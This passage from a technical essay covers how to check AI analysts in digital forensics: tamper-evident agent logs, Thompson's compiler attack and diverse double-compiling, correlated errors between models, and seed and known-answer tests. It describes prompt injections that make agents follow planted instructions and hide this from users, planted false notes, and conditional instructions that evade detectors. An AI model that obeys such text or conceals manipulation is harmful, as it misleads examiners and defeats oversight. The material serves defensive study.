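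SCITT was designed with software in mind, but several people want to use it for AI agents. At the July meeting, Mih reported tests in which seven independent parties exchanged and checked agent records or related evidence. In one test, a Microsoft log and an independent log both registered the same signed statement, and both receipts passed verification. The tests also showed that every party had written its own rules for turning a record into bytes, because two programs can store the same record with its fields in a different order, which changes its hash. Mih proposed that the group adopt a single set of rules.

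The formats for agent records are still individual drafts, which the IETF has not endorsed. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) carefully limits its claim to what an agent "was recorded as doing". *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) would have an independent custodian keep the evidence instead of the agent's operator. Without that separation, people who rely on the log still have to trust the operator (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026).

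It is unclear who will finish this work. The SCITT group discussed winding down, taking on new tasks, or keeping a list of uses that other groups could develop. A separate proposal, IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session to discuss a working group for agent records.

Legal requirements may increase demand for tamper-evident records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, although Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require cryptographic protection. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months, which satisfies most of the rules they reviewed. A forensic laboratory would often need to keep them longer, since a trial or appeal may come years after the examination.

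### False and missing entries

A tamper-evident log is good evidence of what somebody recorded and in what order, but not that the entries are true. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only that its issuer produced it, and that issuers can make false statements by mistake or on purpose. The record of the rhinoceros case could pass every check above and still end with a wrong answer. A log would also perfectly preserve false evidence, such as a phone backup that leaves out a conversation or the forged header in Olympic Destroyer.

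The order of statements in the log can also be misleading, because software may sign several statements before submitting any of them and then submit them in a different order. An operator can also delay publishing a root to gain time to make changes. If roots are normally published on a regular schedule, anyone watching for them can notice the delay.

Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. If an agent acts without going through the recording software, there is no entry to hash, and the hash chain shows no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder in a protected part of the processor that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that nobody had switched off or modified the recorder. They have not built this, and it would not cover actions that bypass the recorder.

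*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) recommends that the user's software, the agent and each service it contacts all keep their own records, linked by shared identifiers. In a forensic laboratory, Autopsy could log the requests it received from the agent, and the agent could separately log the requests it sent. If Autopsy's log had nine requests and the agent's had eight, the examiner would know that one was missing from the agent's log. The comparison would miss any command the agent ran outside Autopsy, so the operating system or the network firewall would have to keep a record too.

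## Checking one tool with another: from Thompson's compiler to AI analysts

A tamper-evident record preserves a wrong answer just as well as a right one, so somebody still has to check the answer. People rarely have time to check everything, so much of the checking falls to a second tool. The second tool adds less if whatever misled the first would mislead it too. Programmers have faced this problem for decades because they all depend on compilers, which can hide their own faults.

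### Thompson's compiler

A compiler produces machine code, called an executable, that is hard to read, so reviewers usually check whether a program is safe by reading its source code. Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that they can read all of the source code and still miss an attack. He had given the text as a lecture the year before, according to *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004).

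The attack works because programmers often use a compiler to build its own next version. Thompson gives a harmless example. In C, the code \v stands for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. To add support for \v, a programmer has to write the number 11 in the compiler's source once and compile it. They can then replace the number with \v, because the new compiler can translate it. The number now exists only in the executable, and each version of the compiler passes it on to the next.

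Thompson hid an attack in the same way:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that whenever the compiler built the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for every user.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change. Whenever the compiler built a new compiler, it inserted both changes.
3. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

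The source code of both the login program and the compiler was then clean. But the official compiler reinserted the attack whenever it compiled either one, so recompiling everything from carefully reviewed source did not help.

Karger and Schell had described the possibility of such an attack in 1974, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. Thompson also tried it on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. The group had a second tool that would have displayed the hidden machine code, the disassembler, but Thompson's test version altered that too.

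Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Coffee draws the more practical lesson that organisations should treat important systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do.

### Diverse double-compiling

An independent rebuild should have exposed the malicious version of Trivy, but a rebuild with a subverted compiler proves very little. In a short 1998 online post, Henry Spencer suggested a way to check the compiler itself. David Wheeler worked out the details in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), which first appeared in 2005.

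Suppose the compiler under suspicion is A, and the defender has its source and a second, unrelated compiler, T. In the simplest case, where A was built from its own source by an earlier copy of itself, the check goes as follows:

1. Compile A's source with A. The result should be identical to A. This step is a control, because if it fails, the defender doesn't have the right source or settings. A subverted compiler can pass it.
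2. Compile A's source with T, and call the result B. The machine code of B will differ from A's, because T translates differently, but B should behave in the same way as A.
3. Compile A's source again, this time with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

An exact match is expected even though two different compilers are involved. Two compilers given a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2 will produce different machine code, but both versions will print 4. A and B are also two versions of one program, and their output is an executable. If A has not been tampered with, A and B produce the same file from the same source. If A contains Thompson's attack, C will lack it because steps 2 and 3 did not use A, so A and C will differ.

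The argument needs four assumptions:

- T, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files must not contain an attack that affects the result in the same way as an attack in A.
- T must interpret the programming language as A's source requires.
- The settings that affect the output must be the same each time.
- The compiler must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.

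The first assumption is less demanding than it may look. T can be slow, buggy or even malicious, as long as nothing in it interferes with this particular compilation. To get past the check, an attacker would have to subvert T as well, in a matching way. Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a compiler from a different organisation, or one much older than A, since its developers could hardly have targeted a program that did not exist yet. A defender could even use an unpublished compiler.

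Wheeler's first test used the Tiny C Compiler as A and the much larger GCC as T. The files did not match. After a long search, Wheeler traced the difference to two non-malicious bugs in the Tiny C Compiler. One made it produce longer instructions than necessary, and the other left two unused bytes unset when it stored certain numbers. After Wheeler worked around both bugs, the files matched exactly.

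*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), a doctoral dissertation, adds a test on a real attack. Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one correct and one with an attack like Thompson's. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so the control step found nothing wrong with either. The full check's output matched the correct compiler exactly but did not match the corrupted one. The differences included code that looked for a login program, which a compiler does not need to do.

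Wheeler then applied the method to GCC, with Intel's compiler as T. This was much harder, but it eventually produced an exact match. Wheeler had first hoped to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the program. Even with a fresh copy, the files differed at first because GCC's build process reused an old library that it was supposed to rebuild.

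A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source. If the source is malicious, the check will still pass, so somebody has to read the source too.

### From compilers to analysts

A second compiler may be a poor check on the first if the two share mistakes. Wheeler had to answer this objection, which matters more for AI analysts than for compilers. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had programmers work separately from the same specification and found that their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replied that shared mistakes matter for his method on only one input, the source of the compiler under test, and that two groups are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident.

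That reply does not apply to two language models examining a disk. They receive many inputs, some chosen by an adversary, and an ordinary mistake is enough to make them miss a finding. Comparing their reports bit by bit doesn't work either, because two models describe the same disk in different words. Software can compare lists, such as the files each model flags as suspicious, but agreement is reassuring only if the models tend to make different mistakes.

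### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of malicious files. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. When both checkers have the same miss rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of files that both miss is

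p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses, which is zero when ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, the checkers miss exactly the same files. For p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The table applies this to 1,000 malicious files, of which each checker misses 100.

| Correlation | Files both checkers miss | First checker's misses that the second catches |
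|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.26 | 33 | 67 |
| 0.36 | 42 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

The values 0.36 and 0.26 come from a test in which Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether claims were true. The first is the correlation between the errors of two models from the same family, and the second is the correlation for two models from different families. In the table, choosing a model from another family would save about nine files in a thousand.

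The benefit was even less certain in the test itself. Pairs from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a different method of reading the models' judgements, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Both methods used small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Accuracy matters more than mixing families. At a correlation of 0.36, reducing both models' miss rates from 10% to 7% would lower the number of files that both miss from 42 to 28. A buyer who picks a less accurate second model because it comes from another company may therefore be worse off.

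### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Newer models may therefore be worse checks on each other than older ones were, although each makes fewer mistakes.

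Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. By a standard formula, a panel of n models is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which here is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise this above 2.6.

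Unanimous agreement was also less reliable than it seemed. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were old by 2026, and people also disagreed on some of the items. But Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

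*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for products in online shops, reported similar numbers. Its 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, and together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, the panel was more accurate than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

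None of these tests used security alerts or seized disks, and a majority vote is a poor rule for triage. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but a user could not have known which one. A security team doesn't need to know, because it can send an alert to an analyst if any checker flags it. An attack then gets through only if every checker misses it. This rule also produces more false alarms. Two checkers that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless alerts could together flag up to 10%.

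Under this rule, the rate that matters is how often all the checkers fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that with three or more checkers, the correlations between pairs do not determine this rate. For example, if three checkers each miss half of all attacks, with no correlation between any two, all three could miss the same attack 25% of the time or never, depending on how their misses overlap. When Chen tested 67 models on mathematics problems, all of them failed on the same 5.2% of problems, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Only 17 problems make up that 5.2%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

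### A second model under attack

An adversary looks for inputs on which models fail, so different models may make the same mistakes more often under attack than in ordinary use. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 models follow planted instructions and hide this from the user. About 8,600 of 272,000 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

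Attacks that beat the most robust model also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. They would rarely have done so if success on one model were unrelated to success on another. This is not surprising, because they were unusually good attacks, but those are the attacks on which a defender wants a second opinion. A weaker model is therefore a poor check on a stronger one. The reverse is more promising, as the organisers found 95 attacks that beat Qwen, an open model, but none of the commercial models.

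Two models can also miss the same evidence for reasons unrelated to their training. In the rhinoceros demonstration, a second model with the same text-only connection would not have received the photographs either. An ordinary image viewer would have been a better second checker there, and in Nakajima's test, so would a short script that lists every scheduled task. These tools are much less capable than a language model, but like Wheeler's second compiler, they only have to be immune to the attack that worked on the first tool.

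### Planting known findings

A team can also test a tool by planting known findings, called seeds, in the real material and checking whether the tool reports them. Forensic tool testing does something similar before a product goes into use, but seeds test the tool during the investigation, with its current settings and whatever else it has read.

Suppose a fault makes the tool hide 35% of findings at random. With five independent seeds, the chance that it reports them all is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so the seeds expose the fault about 88% of the time. Detecting smaller faults as reliably takes many more seeds.

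| Share of findings the fault hides | Chance that 5 seeds expose it | Chance that 20 seeds expose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 35% | 88% | More than 99.9% |

A missed seed does not prove that anyone attacked the tool. A tool that normally misses 10% of findings will miss at least one of five seeds 41% of the time, so the team has to know its normal miss rate first. The seeds also have to differ from one another. If all five are nearly the same file, the tool will probably find all of them or none, and the chance of exposing the fault falls towards 35%.

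Seeds cannot expose an attack that affects only the attacker's own file. The attack hides 0% of the seeds, so the formula gives a zero chance of detection however many are added. In the rhinoceros case, the planted note concerned only two photographs. An examiner could have added a hundred seeds elsewhere on the disk, and the model might have reported every one while still leaving out the rhinos. Similarly, the text that fooled Cylance lowered suspicion only of the files that contained it.

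Placing seeds close to suspicious material helps against some of these attacks. In one version of Nakajima's attack, the agent reported no threat after reading a list of scheduled tasks. If the examiner had added a known malicious task to that list, the same report would have been obviously wrong. An attacker can avoid this by writing text that excuses only one task by name. Seeds also create work, since an examiner must add them only to a working copy, record each one, and make sure none appears in the final report as evidence.

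### Tests with a known answer

Known-answer detection tests the suspect's own text, which seeds can't do. The best-known version is DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025. The defender gives a separate model a simple instruction with a known answer, such as repeating a secret word, and then adds the suspicious text. If the model repeats the word, the text has not taken control of it. If it doesn't, the text probably contains an instruction, and the software flags it.

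An attacker who knows about the check could try to write an instruction that takes effect only during a forensic task, so that the model still repeats the secret word. Attackers beat another defence, MELON, with conditional instructions of this kind.

Breitinger and colleagues propose testing the examiner's setup instead of the evidence. Before the agent reads the real disk, the examiner plants a harmless instruction and checks whether the agent follows it. This tests the model together with its standing prompt, the client program and all the connected tools, any of which may affect the result. The examiner can also repeat the test during the investigation, in case an update makes the setup vulnerable. Breitinger and colleagues have not tried the test.

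The examiner learns much more if the agent follows the instruction than if it doesn't, because a model can resist one wording every time and follow another every time, as GPT-4o did in Shah's test.

Both methods also have a more basic gap because they look for instructions, and a false claim can mislead an agent without containing any. Suppose the rhinoceros note had contained only its false claim, without the order to disregard the earlier label. A model that read the claim during known-answer detection would still repeat the secret word, because nothing had told it to do otherwise. Even if the setup had passed its test the day before, the agent could accept the claim and report that the disk has no pictures of rhinos.

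This gap could matter a great deal, because in Pandey and Bhujang's log test, direct commands failed to change gpt-4o-mini's classifications, while false claims of approval often did. A test that used only a direct command would have cleared that model for work. An examiner could instead plant a false claim, such as a note that misdescribes a known photograph, and see whether the agent checks the note against the photograph. Passing would be good evidence about claims the agent can check, but weak evidence about other claims.

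Another option is to ask a model the same question in opposite forms. If it answers yes when asked whether a disk contains pictures of rhinos, and yes again when asked separately whether the disk contains none, one answer is wrong, and an examiner can tell without knowing what is on the disk. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs of opposite claims to find errors that two models shared. For written answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The remaining errors did not produce a contradiction in both models. A convincing false note would probably cause errors like these, because it gives a model the same reason to answer both questions wrongly.

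### The human as second checker

People's mistakes overlap less than models' do. Kohli made the same calculation for the people who judged the sentences and got 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But those people had not seen the models' answers, whereas an analyst reviewing an AI tool's work usually sees its verdict first.

Breitinger and colleagues take their account of automation bias from an experiment published in 1999 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers with the aid did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They overlooked events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted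 them.

Both errors have equivalents in an investigation. An analyst may overlook an intrusion because the triage model closed the alert, or believe a false alarm about a harmless program, like the Microsoft Edge update task that Nakajima's agent flagged. The size of the effect could be quite different in a SOC than in a flight simulator.

Even moderate automation bias removes much of the benefit of a second checker. Suppose a tool and a reviewer each miss 10% of attacks when working alone. If the reviewer always worked independently, together they would miss 1%. If the reviewer instead accepts half of the tool's verdicts without looking and checks the rest independently, the reviewer will fail to catch 55% of the tool's misses. Together they will then miss 5.5% of attacks, the same as two such tools whose misses have a correlation of 0.5.

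Reviewers who do look may find nothing wrong in what they read. For most attacks, the competition counted a success only if the model's final answer concealed the attack. Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent's record of tool calls could reveal the manipulation, but these records are too long and complicated for most users to inspect. A vague warning from the model doesn't help much either. In scoring their own attacks, Breitinger and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a success unless the model's warning was specific enough to direct the examiner to the error.

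The simplest way to keep a reviewer independent is to hide the tool's verdict until the reviewer has reached one. Nobody has time to do this for every alert, but a team can do it for a random sample of the alerts the tool closed. If 5% of closed alerts were really attacks, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 64% of the time. If only one in a thousand were, the chance would be about 2%. Sampling can therefore reveal a tool that often fails, but it will usually miss an intruder who has hidden a single alert. Teams can also test the reviewers by seeding the tool's output with a few verdicts they know to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct.
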